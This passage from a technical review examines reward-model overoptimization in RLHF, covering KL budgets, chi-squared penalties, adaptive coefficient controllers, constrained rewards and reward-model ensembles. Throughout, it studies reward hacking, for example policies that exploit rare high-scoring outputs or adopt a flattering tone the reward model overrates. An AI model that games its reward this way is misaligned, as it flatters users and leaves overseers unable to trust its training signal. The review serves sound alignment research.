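Aouad and colleagues tested the rule on real text. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold rewards, and the proxies were language models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from a chatbot comparison site, sampled 600 responses to each, and paired the responses to get 300 comparisons per prompt. They increased M by adding prompts. For evaluation, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and optimised using best-of-n, with n up to 8,192, and *exponential tilting*, which reweights the sampled responses in the same way as the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective.

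For ten values of M, they recorded the highest mean gold reward at any level of optimisation and fitted straight lines to these maxima against √log M, log M, √M and M. For best-of-n, the table gives each fit's R², the share of the variation it explains.

| Proxy and labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, clean | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
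| 1.7 billion, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

The results clearly rule out a gain that grows in proportion to M or √M. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, √log M predicted the gain significantly better than log M. For the smallest proxy, the two fit about equally well, with log M slightly ahead when the labels were noisy, meaning that a third of them differed from the clean ones. The two are hard to tell apart because log M only doubles over the whole experiment, and over that range √log M is nearly linear in log M.

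The gold rewards were not quite normally distributed. For all four prompts the researchers examined, the distribution had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones. The fit held anyway, which suggests that the rule doesn't depend much on normality.

However, the fits concern the height of the peak, and a developer who wants a KL budget needs its location. Best-of-8,192 reaches only about 8 nats, and tilting a pool of 8,192 responses can't exceed log 8,192, or 9 nats, so the experiment could not have reached the 12.6 nats predicted for the largest datasets. The best-of-n formula may also overstate the KL for some prompts. Beirami and colleagues give an example in which the three best responses have reference probabilities of 10%, 0.1% and 0.001%. The real KL levels off once best-of-n reliably finds one of them and rises again only when n is large enough to find the next, while the formula's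 value rises steadily.

The experiment also involved no policy training and no human labels. The limit on the gain still applies to a trained policy, but reinforcement learning uses KL much less efficiently than best-of-n, so a policy that has moved 12 nats may still be far below the limit. Stopping a reinforcement-learning run at log(pM) could therefore end it long before it had used all the useful information in the data.

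### When a tiny KL hides a large change

A limit on KL works badly when a few responses have enormous proxy rewards. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, meaning that exp(sx) · P(X > x) grows without limit for every s > 0. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target mean proxy reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target while staying within the limit.

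Their construction has three steps:

1. Choose a high threshold t and a target gain g.
2. Make responses that score above t more likely, all by the same factor, until their total probability is g/t.
3. Make all other responses slightly less likely, again by a common factor, so that the probabilities sum to one.

The boosted responses score at least t and make up a fraction g/t of outputs, so they add at least about g to the mean score. The KL is roughly (g/t) · log[(g/t) / P(X > t)]. If the scores have a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL goes to zero as t rises.

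The next table shows this calculation for g = 10. The heavy tail is a power law, with P(X > t) = 1/t³, and the light tail is exponential, with P(X > t) = exp(−t). The mean gain is about 15 in every power-law case and 10 in every exponential case.

| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding it | KL, power-law tail | KL, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
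| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the power-law policy behaves like the reference policy 999 times out of 1,000 and otherwise writes something with an extremely high score. If those scores are errors and the true reward has light tails, the true reward barely changes despite the huge rise in the proxy, because a KL divergence of 0.02 nats is too small to move it much. A KL limit contains the damage here, but no limit is tight enough to make the proxy's gain believable.

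Kwa and colleagues point out that such policies exist, but training may not find them. They worry more about runs that hold KL at a fixed target. Once a policy reaches that target, it can raise its proxy reward further only by giving something up, and they expect it to sacrifice ordinary quality to make its rare high-scoring responses score even higher. They present this as a likely outcome in a toy model and have no experiment supporting it.

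Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model and 16,000 strings from a chat model with the larger one. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random tokens. Samples of this size would almost certainly miss a one-in-a-billion response, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring strings directly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by 13 nats and the mean reward by only about 0.02. These results are reassuring for those two models. A developer could also cap the reward, which rules out a heavy upper tail but ignores any real differences above the cap.

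Kwa and colleagues show that lowering β raises the true reward without limit if the proxy's error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw the true reward fall, which Kwa and colleagues think happened because the error was not independent of it. The result can fail even under assumptions only somewhat weaker than independence. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the proxy is right on average at every level of true reward, but it is noisy for responses within one standard deviation of the mean and exact for all others. Nearly all the highest proxy scores then go to mediocre responses with large positive errors, so harder selection never raises the mean true reward above one standard deviation. A reward model can therefore be unbiased on the reference policy's responses and still fail to pick out the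 best ones.

### χ² divergence and correlated proxies

KL adds up the logarithms of the probability ratios, so a response that has become a million times likelier counts only three times as much, per appearance, as one that has become a hundred times likelier. *χ² divergence* (chi-squared) uses the ratios themselves:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π₀(y) · (π(y)/π₀(y) − 1)²

This equals the average ratio π/π₀ over the policy's own responses, minus one. The table compares the two measures when there are only two possible responses and the policy makes the second one more likely.

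| Reference probability of the second response | New probability | KL, nats | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 9.8 |
| 0.000001 | 0.038 | 0.36 | 1,444 |

All three changes count almost equally toward a KL limit. They are very different for a reward model, because its training data would include the second response often in the first case and probably never in the third.

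Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this into a guarantee about the true reward. Rescale the proxy reward P and the true reward T so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the reference policy's responses, and let c be their correlation, which must be positive. One can always write

P = c · T + √(1 − c²) · W

where W is the part of the proxy unrelated to T, and also has standard deviation 1. When the policy changes, the mean of W can rise by at most √χ². The rest of the proxy's gain must come from T, so

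gain in T ≥ [gain in P − √((1 − c²) · χ²)] / c

Every term on the right-hand side can be measured without true rewards for the new policy. The correlation is measured on the reference policy's responses, and the other terms are calculated from the proxy and the two policies' probabilities. If that side is positive, the true reward has improved, no matter how the reward model's errors are arranged.

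This makes it possible to calculate a safe distance in advance. Suppose the proxy rewards are normally distributed over the reference policy's responses, and the policy is the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective. The guarantee then depends only on c and the KL:

| Correlation c | KL at the largest guaranteed gain | Largest guaranteed gain, standard deviations | KL at which the guarantee runs out |
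|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 1.37 |
| 0.99 | 1.41 | 1.13 | 2.83 |

These distances are tiny next to the tens of nats that RLHF runs often cover. They are so short because the guarantee must hold even for the worst possible arrangement of errors. If the true and proxy rewards were jointly normal instead, a correlation of 0.8 would give a true gain of 0.67 standard deviations at 0.35 nats, and the gain would keep growing as the policy moved further. The safe distance for any reward model lies somewhere between these extremes, and the correlation alone isn't enough to determine where.

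The shape of the policy matters as well as its distance. The KL-penalised solution multiplies probabilities by an exponential of the reward, which inflates the χ². A χ² penalty instead gives weights that rise linearly with the reward above some cut-off and are zero below it. One such policy drops every response with a below-average score and weights the others by how far they exceed the average. With c = 0.8 again, its KL is 0.98 nats, its proxy gain is 1.25 standard deviations, and its guaranteed true gain is 0.47. At the same KL, the exponential policy has a higher proxy gain, 1.40, but no guaranteed true gain.

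Laidlaw and colleagues therefore propose maximising

mean proxy reward − σ_P · √(1 − c²) · √χ²

where σ_P is the standard deviation of the proxy reward before rescaling. The coefficient is no longer a free choice, since both factors come from the reference policy's responses. They acknowledge that maximising this may not bring any improvement, only that it avoids ending up worse than the reference policy.

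In the RLHF experiment, the reference policy scored 16.37 on a gold reward that measured quality. Training with no penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and a χ² penalty raised it to 16.94. These are medians of five runs, using the best coefficient tested for each penalty. The KL runs varied by about 0.27, so the 0.13 difference between the two penalties could be chance. The χ² runs varied less, and χ² penalties generally seemed to work over a wider range of coefficients. Picking the best coefficient required the gold reward, so the experiment doesn't show how well the calculated coefficient would have done.

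For a single reply, comparing the two policies' actions is equivalent to comparing the situations they lead to, but this isn't true for a system that acts over many turns. In a simulation of insulin dosing, Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy drove patients' glucose far outside the healthy range even though its individual doses differed only slightly from the reference policy's.

### A version for direct preference training

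DPO has no separate reward model to penalise, so *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) builds χ² into DPO's formula. Its method, χPO, replaces DPO's implied reward, log(π/π₀), with π/π₀ + log(π/π₀). The added ratio acts as a χ² penalty, and the logarithm keeps probabilities from reaching zero. With a penalty coefficient λ and rewards that span a range R, the optimal policy can make a response at most about 1 + R/λ times as likely as it was under π₀, compared with exp(R/λ) times under a KL penalty. When R/λ = 10, those limits are about 11 and 22,000.

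Their guarantee is that the trained policy's true reward falls short of any other policy's by at most an amount proportional to √(C/M). Here M is the number of comparisons, and C = 1 + χ² is larger when the reference policy's responses cover that other policy less well. The trained policy therefore does about as well as any policy the data cover well, which also rules out ending up much worse than the reference. DPO's guarantee depends instead on the coverage value for the worst-covered policy that training could produce, which can be far larger.

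To keep the shortfall fixed, the data must grow in proportion to C. Best-of-n has a χ² of at most (n−1)²/(2n−1), or about n/2, by a bound in Mroueh's paper, while its KL is about log n. The data sufficient for a given n therefore grows in proportion to n, so the KL budget grows like log M. This agrees with the rule from Aouad and colleagues, although the argument is quite different and does not assume normal rewards.

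Neither argument gives the constant. The constant in Huang and colleagues' guarantee includes exp(2R), which is about 22,000 for rewards ranging from 0 to 5. The best λ also depends on how well the data cover good policies and on those policies' true reward, and they say it is unclear how to choose it from data. Setting λ proportional to 1/√M by default gives a weaker guarantee, in which the shortfall grows with C rather than √C.

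### How large can the reward model's error become?

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the difference between the objective a developer measures and the one that uses the true reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most the sum of three errors:

- **Sampling error**, from using a limited number of prompts and responses.
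- **Reward-shift error**, which is √(1 + χ²) · E, where E is the reward model's root-mean-square error on responses like those it was trained on.
- **Clipping error**, which arises because training code often cuts off extreme log-ratios when it estimates the KL.

The χ² in this bound measures distance from the reward model's training data, including any change in the prompts. This is more relevant than distance from the reference policy, because the training data may not be centred on that policy.

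A developer can calculate an upper bound on the sampling error. For 10,000 prompts with four responses each, log-ratios cut off at ±10 and β = 0.05, the error is at most 0.044 with 95% confidence. Tang and colleagues derive a rule for the cut-off, which here would clip the most extreme 4.4% of the log-ratios. Another rule sets the number of responses per prompt, and the best number is about four if processing a new prompt takes eight times as much compute as generating one more response. These rules make the measurement of the objective more precise, but they don't make the reward model more accurate.

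The reward-shift term is the one that matters for the safe distance, and it grows quickly. Suppose E is 0.1, the prompts haven't changed and the reward model was trained on the reference policy's responses. Best-of-7, at a KL of 1.1 nats, then has an error of at most 0.19. For best-of-200, at 4.3 nats, the bound reaches 1, the whole range of the reward, so it rules nothing out. The bound is even looser for trained policies. If a long response has small, unrelated shifts at each token, 1 + χ² is about exp(2K), so at 10 nats the factor multiplying E, which is the square root of 1 + χ², is about 22,000.

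Tang and colleagues note that E usually can't be determined from preference labels. They conclude that the error should shrink with more preference data and with data closer to what the policy now writes, but they don't derive a rule for how many labels to collect.

### What a developer could estimate before training

The correlation between proxy and true reward is the most useful quantity that can feasibly be measured. If people rated 1,000 fresh responses from the reference policy and the correlation were about 0.8, the estimate would typically be accurate to within about 0.02. The same ratings would give the spread σ of the true reward, and therefore the largest possible gain at any KL. Rater noise would lower the measured correlation and inflate the estimate of σ, so some responses should get several ratings. The proxy's tails can be checked without human labels, by sampling responses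 and searching for high-scoring strings.

The number of comparisons is known, but p is not, so log(pM) gives only a rough upper estimate of how far the data can help. The overestimation rate ω and the χ² of the finished policy both depend on how training changes the policy. Even during training, χ² is difficult to estimate. A response that has become a million times likelier but still appears only once in 10,000 samples adds 100 to the χ² and almost nothing to the KL. A batch of 1,000 responses would miss it nine times out of ten.

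A trial with best-of-n would come closest to a direct forecast. Before any reinforcement learning, a developer could have people rate the highest-scoring responses at several values of n and see whether quality was still rising. The proxy reward at which the ratings stopped improving would then be a point to start checking the trained policy. It would be a better guide than KL because the two methods behave more alike at equal proxy reward than at equal KL, so the result would not convert into a KL budget for reinforcement learning.

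## How is the KL coefficient set, and does adapting it help?

Nobody can yet calculate in advance how far a policy can safely move, so developers either choose the KL coefficient β by trial and error or choose a target distance and let software adjust β to reach it. Adjusting β makes the final distance more predictable, but developers still have to choose the target, and the usual adjustment rules don't include a check on whether the learned reward is still trustworthy.

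### Tuning a fixed coefficient

Developers tune β by training several policies with different values, scoring each with an evaluator not used in training, and keeping the best. The chosen value varies between tasks. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts.

The training reward can't show which KL coefficient is best, because a weaker penalty generally gives a higher score. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the coefficient, plotted the final reward-model score against KL, and found nearly the same curve for PPO and for its own method. Such a curve shows how much the proxy reward rises with each extra nat of KL. Finding where true quality peaks requires human ratings or a stronger reward model.

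Besides limiting the reward model's errors, the penalty also helps keep text coherent and preserve skills the model already has. In two tasks, Ziegler and colleagues relied on it for coherence because they had asked labellers to judge only the text's style. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the loss of earlier abilities closely tracked the KL between the original and trained policies. A rule that set β only from the reward model's accuracy could therefore give the wrong value for coherence or for preserving skills.

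### Why the same coefficient gives different distances

As Dong, Lee and colleagues proved in *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026), the KL of the exact solution to the penalised objective grows with 1/β at a rate equal to the variance of the reward, under the resulting policy, divided by β. If the reward is normally distributed over the reference policy's responses, with standard deviation σ, this adds up to

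KL = σ² / (2β²)

| β | KL if σ = 0.5 | KL if σ = 1 | KL if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 12.5 | 50 | 200 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 200 | 800 |

Ziegler and colleagues removed part of this variation by rescaling the reward model's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the reference policy's responses. That fixes the average spread across all prompts, but the spread still differs from prompt to prompt. If responses to one prompt vary twice as much in score as responses to another, the ideal policy moves four times as many nats on the first prompt. The Anthropic policy that was over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness may have had this kind of problem.

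A real run may also never reach the endpoint the formula describes. On a task with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues found that after 2 million training samples, their policies earned well below the best possible reward for their KL. Longer training closed most of the gap. How far a policy moves at a given β therefore also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. Runs that differed only in their random seed sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare, so the researchers wrote a rule that adjusts β during training.

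### The coefficient as a Lagrange multiplier

Suppose a developer wants the highest expected proxy reward within a KL budget of K nats. The standard way to solve such a problem is to put the constraint into the objective with a multiplier, which here is β:

L(π, β) = expected proxy reward − β · (KL − K)

For any fixed β, the term βK is a constant, so the best policy is the same as in the ordinary penalised objective. The right β is the one at which that policy's KL is exactly K, or zero if the policy would stay within the budget anyway. This suggests an update rule known as dual descent:

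β ← max(0, β + η · (KL − K))

where η is a step size. If the policy is over budget, the penalty rises, and if it is under budget, the penalty falls. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the same kind of update as standard for other constraints in RLHF, such as a minimum safety score.

At the optimum, the multiplier β equals the extra proxy reward the policy would gain from one more nat of KL. For a normally distributed reward, the largest gain within K nats is σ√(2K), so β is σ/√(2K). With σ = 1, it is 0.25 at 8 nats and 0.1 at 50 nats. A fixed β stops the policy where another nat would add less than β to the proxy reward. A fixed budget stops it at a set distance regardless of how much another nat would add, and neither rule uses the true reward.

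A KL penalty with the right β and a KL budget give the same ideal policy, but a run that adjusts β to meet a budget can exceed that budget during training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), which limits harmful output rather than KL, notes that learned multipliers guarantee the constraint only for an average over the policies visited in training, and that developers can't average the parameters of a large model. It instead proposes a fixed penalty that applies only when the policy exceeds the limit.

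### Controllers that hold a target distance

The rule from Ziegler and colleagues measures the KL from the reference policy, compares it with the target K and changes β by a small percentage:

error = clip( (KL − K) / K, −0.2, 0.2 )

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · error)

They set K to 10 nats when training a model to write cheerful text and 6 nats for vivid description. Here are three updates with a target of 10 nats, a starting β of 0.1 and made-up KL readings.

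| Update | Measured KL | Relative error | Error after clipping | New β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.1020 |
| 2 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.1030 |
| 3 | 7 | −0.30 | −0.20 | 0.1010 |

Because of the clipping, β can change by at most 2% per update, so doubling it takes 35 updates. This keeps noisy KL measurements from causing large swings in β, but it also makes the rule slow to correct itself. The KL is zero at the start of a run, so β falls by 2% at every update until the KL reaches 80% of its target. If that takes 100 updates, β drops to 13% of its initial value, and the policy may then overshoot. Something similar may have happened in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), where the reward of a PPO run with an adaptive controller began to fall partway through. The paper attributes the fall to the policy having moved so far that the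 KL term dominated the objective.

Variants of this rule are still in use. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) used it with a multiplier of 0.2 instead of 0.1. *PowerGenie* (2026), which designs electronic circuits, multiplies β by an exponential of the gap between the measured KL and the target. *Pixelis* (2026), which trains a model to reason about images, adds two terms borrowed from industrial control, one for the accumulated error and one for the latest change in the error. It aims for 0.10 to 0.20 nats *per token*, or 10 to 20 nats over a 100-token response, and reports that the extra terms make the KL settle faster and overshoot less.

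PPO originally came with an adaptive penalty too, but it applied to the KL between the old policy and the new one at each update. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) halved the penalty's coefficient, c (distinct from β), after an update if the KL was below the target divided by 1.5, and doubled it if the KL was above 1.5 times the target. With a target of 0.01 nats, c therefore stays the same as long as the KL is between 0.0067 and 0.015.

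They compared this rule with fixed values of c and with clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and a score of 1 matches the best result on that task.

| Limit on each update | Settings tried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −0.39 |
| Fixed c | 4 | 0.62 to 0.72 |
| Adaptive c | 3 | 0.68 to 0.74 |
| Clipping | 3 | 0.70 to 0.82 |

The best adaptive setting beat the best fixed one by only 0.02, which could easily be chance with three runs per task. The worst adaptive setting beat the worst fixed one by 0.06. So adapting c may have reduced the harm from a bad setting, but it hardly improved on a good fixed one.

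Both rules respond only to the KL. In the example of the South African president, a controller with a target of 2.02 nats would bring β to 0.25 and hold the policy there. At that point the policy mostly gives the padded answer, and the true reward is lower than it was at 0.30 nats. The controller would do the same thing if people really did prefer the padded answer, because the KL measurements would be the same.

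### Setting a limit on the reward instead

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used evidence about true quality to set the limit. They looked for the *proxy point*, the value of a proxy reward beyond which more optimisation makes responses worse, then trained policies to reach that value without exceeding it.

In one study, researchers trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using two rewards. One, METEOR, compares the wording of a reply with a reference reply, and the other measures whether the two replies have the same intent. An average of other text-quality measures stood in for the true reward. When they trained on either reward alone, with no KL penalty, this average rose and then fell. They then fitted a surface to the results from all the runs, and it peaked at a different pair of reward values from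 those where the average had peaked for each reward alone. A limit found for one reward may therefore be wrong once training combines it with another.

One of their methods turns the usual problem around. The policy stays as close as possible to the reference policy, subject to each reward reaching its proxy point. Each reward has its own multiplier, which changes in proportion to the shortfall:

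weight ← weight + η · (proxy point − current reward)

If the reward overshoots, its weight falls and can become negative, so training pushes the reward back down. In another version the weight stops at zero, which is simpler but lets a reward rise past its proxy point if training on the other reward raises it too. In both versions, the KL ends up as large as reaching the targets requires.

Finding the proxy points requires access to the true reward. Moskovitz and colleagues first found them using several complete training runs. They then developed a method that needs only one run, during which it periodically queries the stand-in for the true reward and uses the results to choose the next targets. This method comes closest to a trust region of those described here, because new evaluations can move the limit during training. But it doesn't compare the actual improvement from a step with the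 predicted improvement, and in real RLHF each query would require collecting human ratings. Moskovitz and colleagues report that the constraints improved evaluation performance, but they tested them on a small model and without human judges.

A cap on the reward also can't distinguish responses similar to the reward model's training data from unfamiliar ones with the same score. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, criticize both reward caps and KL penalties for not taking into account where that data lies. The right strength is therefore hard to determine, and a limit strict enough to be safe can keep the policy away from good responses that the reward model would have judged correctly.

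### Adaptive and constant penalties in robot control

The clearest recent evidence for adapting the coefficient comes from robot control. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned policies trained on recorded behaviour, guided by a *critic*, a network that predicts future reward. Their method adjusts the KL coefficient by dual descent to keep the policy within a constant budget. It succeeded 68% of the time across 50 simulated tasks, compared with 35% for a version with a constant coefficient and 46% for the best competing method.

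They justify adaptation with a bound on how far errors in the critic can shift the ideal policy. If every score is wrong by at most ε, the ideal policies for the learned and true scores differ by at most 2ε/β nats, where β is the KL coefficient. With ε = 0.1, that is 0.2 nats at β = 1 and 4 nats at β = 0.05. They conclude that no fixed coefficient can be right for both good and bad critics, because a high one makes too little use of a good critic and a low one exposes the policy to a bad critic's errors. This is a good argument for changing the coefficient when the critic's accuracy changes. But their rule changes it in response to the KL, which doesn't show how accurate the critic is.

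The results also depended on how the penalty entered training. When it was a separate term in the loss, which resembles the usual arrangement in RLHF, an adaptive coefficient still beat a constant one on the two tasks compared. In other tests, however, the KL drifted well above its target because the critic's influence could outweigh the penalty. Building the coefficient into the process that generates actions kept the KL close to the target.

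The best budget depended on the task. In a detailed comparison of budgets from 0.5 to 4 nats, tight budgets worked best on all four tasks, but one group of puzzles did better with larger budgets. The researchers could see this because the simulator reports whether a robot succeeded. The critic also kept learning during training, whereas the reward model in standard RLHF is frozen.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that, for language models, shrinking the KL coefficient on a fixed schedule worked better than keeping it constant, but not as well as resetting the reference policy.

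### Different penalties for different responses

A single β penalizes every kind of movement away from the reference policy at the same rate. Some newer methods vary β across responses or tokens, or lower the reward itself where it seems unreliable.

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a method that gives each pair of responses its own KL coefficient, β. The method combines the outputs of the current and reference policies to estimate the policy that a slightly higher or lower β would produce, without training extra models. After each step, the average of the individual coefficients becomes the new starting value.

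*KLip-PPO* (2026) shows that PPO's clipping is a kind of adaptive penalty at the token level. With a single coefficient c on the per-update distance, each sampled token's gradient is proportional to A + c/w, where A is the token's advantage and w is its probability ratio. If c can differ between tokens, setting it to zero inside the clip range and to −A·w wherever clipping would block the gradient gives exactly the clipped objective. This may help explain why clipping did better than a single adaptive coefficient in the robotics tests.

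Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Importance Sampling*, replace the probability ratio with a smooth weight that depends on both the previous policy and the reference policy. In three runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this gave 14.8% more reward than PPO with 16.0% less KL from the reference. The reward was a reward model's score, so the result shows more proxy reward for less movement from the reference.

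*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) leaves the KL penalty alone and lowers the reward of responses about which the reward model is uncertain. If the plausible scores for a response are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s, its effective reward is

μ − s² / (2c′)

where c′ is a separate coefficient that controls caution. With c′ = 0.5, a response with a mean score of 2 counts as 1.96 if s is 0.2, but only 1 if s is 1. The paper sets c′ equal to β for simplicity, while noting that they play different roles. One consequence is that lowering β lets the policy move further and also makes it more cautious about uncertain responses.

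Dai and colleagues instead estimate which tokens are plausible given the reward model's training data. Their method assigns the lowest possible value to all other tokens and leaves the values of plausible tokens unchanged. The reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.9% of comparisons when responses stayed within the training data, but on 58.1% when they did not.

These methods are worth using only if they beat a well-tuned fixed β, and few published comparisons test this directly. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) does. Its method suppresses updates where the reward model seems unreliable, based on how easily a response's advantage could change sign. On Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter policy, it reached a higher peak gold reward than any fixed β the researchers tried. They argue that their method controls the direction in which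 a policy moves, while β controls how far it moves. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty affected gold reward much as early stopping did. The comparison covers one small model and uses a gold reward instead of human judges.

Other tests are less encouraging. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compared several methods on a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, with no KL penalty in any run. Plain PPO improved the gold reward by 1.20 at its peak, compared with 0.96 for the method from Dai and colleagues and 1.00 for subtracting the disagreement among several reward models. Either method may do better with other models or settings, but the results show that caution about uncertain responses can lead to a smaller gain in gold reward than plain PPO achieves.

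### What developers do now

Most RLHF implementations still use a KL penalty as of 2026, according to Lambert's textbook. In his lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert says that practice has moved back from adaptive controllers to a small fixed β, or to no penalty at all. TRL, Hugging Face's training library, included an adaptive controller in version 0.11.4, but its developers later deleted it. The open-instruct library uses a fixed β of 0.05. The lecture gives no reason for the change. One plausible reason is that developers who save the policy at regular intervals can evaluate the saved versions afterwards and choose how far the policy should move, without a controller.

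Where a program can check the answer, many developers have dropped the penalty. The reasons they give have little to do with learned rewards:

- **GLM-5** removed it to speed up improvement, as Lambert reports.
- **Kimi**, from K2 to K3, has used neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy.
- **TMax**, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, which Lambert helped develop, dropped it after a test. A small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward.

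In TMax, the main problem was the gap between the policy being trained and the software that had generated its samples. Training became less stable when tasks took more than ten turns, and the problem did not appear in tasks of fewer than five. A penalty for moving away from the *original* model does little to reduce this gap, so developers of multi-turn agents now mostly limit how far the policy moves from the one that produced the samples.

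Lambert adds that verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models. The success of these recipes is therefore weak evidence about training on a learned reward without the penalty.

### Is a smaller region the wrong remedy?

The *Wasserstein* paper argues against distance limits in general, on the grounds that they can block valuable improvements and hide the question of what the policy should be optimising. Its alternative method treats as plausible every reward whose scores for a prompt differ from the reward model's by at most δ in total. A policy's *regret* under one of these rewards is how far it falls short of the best policy for that reward. The method looks for the policy whose worst regret across these rewards is smallest.

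For example, take three responses with proxy rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The paper's formula gives these probabilities:

| δ | Response scoring 2 | Response scoring 1 | Response scoring 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

When there is little uncertainty about the reward, the policy always gives the highest-scoring response. As uncertainty grows, it also gives other responses, starting with the one with the next-highest score. In practice, the training code adds a bonus to the rewards of high-scoring responses that the policy rarely gives.

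This method improved the gold reward by 1.43 at its peak, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. A more conventional robust method, which maximises the worst-case reward instead of minimising the worst-case regret, reached only 0.79. These are averages over five runs. The researchers used the stronger reward model to tune the settings. No run had a KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method beats a tuned β.

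Limiting the distance limits the damage, even though the objection is right that a smaller region leaves the wrong objective in place. The same paper proves a bound on the reward model's average error that grows with the KL. Suppose the reward model badly overrates 1% of the reference policy's responses and judges all others correctly. A policy within 0.5 nats of the reference can give the overrated responses at most 22% of the time. At 2 nats the limit is 58%, and at 4.6 nats the policy can give them every time. So the bound protects at short distances, but that protection is gone well before the tens of nats that many RLHF runs cover.

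The regret method doesn't remove the need to keep the policy near a reference either. As δ grows, its ideal policy approaches equal probability for every response, which for text would mean almost pure gibberish. A strong KL penalty instead returns the policy to the reference. In the experiments, gold reward could still fall under every method once the policy had moved too far. The best version of the regret method also increases δ in proportion to the KL from the reference policy, on the assumption that the reward model's errors grow with distance.

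## Can a training run detect that its reward model has become inaccurate?

A training run can detect some of its reward model's errors without asking people, but it tends to miss errors that the reward model makes consistently and confidently. The KL divergence from the reference policy is a weak warning sign on its own. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that a policy can adopt a flattering tone that the reward model overrates while barely increasing the KL, so severe overoptimization can occur even under a strict KL limit.

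Researchers have therefore looked for warning signs in the reward model and in the updates it produces. They can use these signs, like the kernel error bound in engineering, to estimate the reward model's error without evaluating the true objective again. But no proof comparable to the one for that bound exists for a reward model in real use, so the support for each check comes mostly from experiments.

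### Disagreement among reward models

The oldest check is to train several reward models on the same comparisons and see where their scores differ. The shared data should make their scores similar on familiar responses, but scores on unfamiliar responses depend more on random details of training, such as the order of the examples.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this in an open-source version of Gao and colleagues' experiment, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Each ensemble had five reward models that differed only in random seed. In some experiments they also flipped 25% of the preference labels to simulate disagreement among people. They combined the five scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance. The table applies these rules to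 made-up scores with λ = 0.5.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar answer | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Answer that one model overrates | 1, 1, 1, 1, 7 | 2.2 | 1.0 | −0.68 |
| Answer that all five overrate | 3.8, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1, 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.99 |

Suppose people would score these three answers 2, 1 and 1. The mean ranks the second answer above the first, and both pessimistic rules correct that. All three rules wrongly rank the third answer highest.

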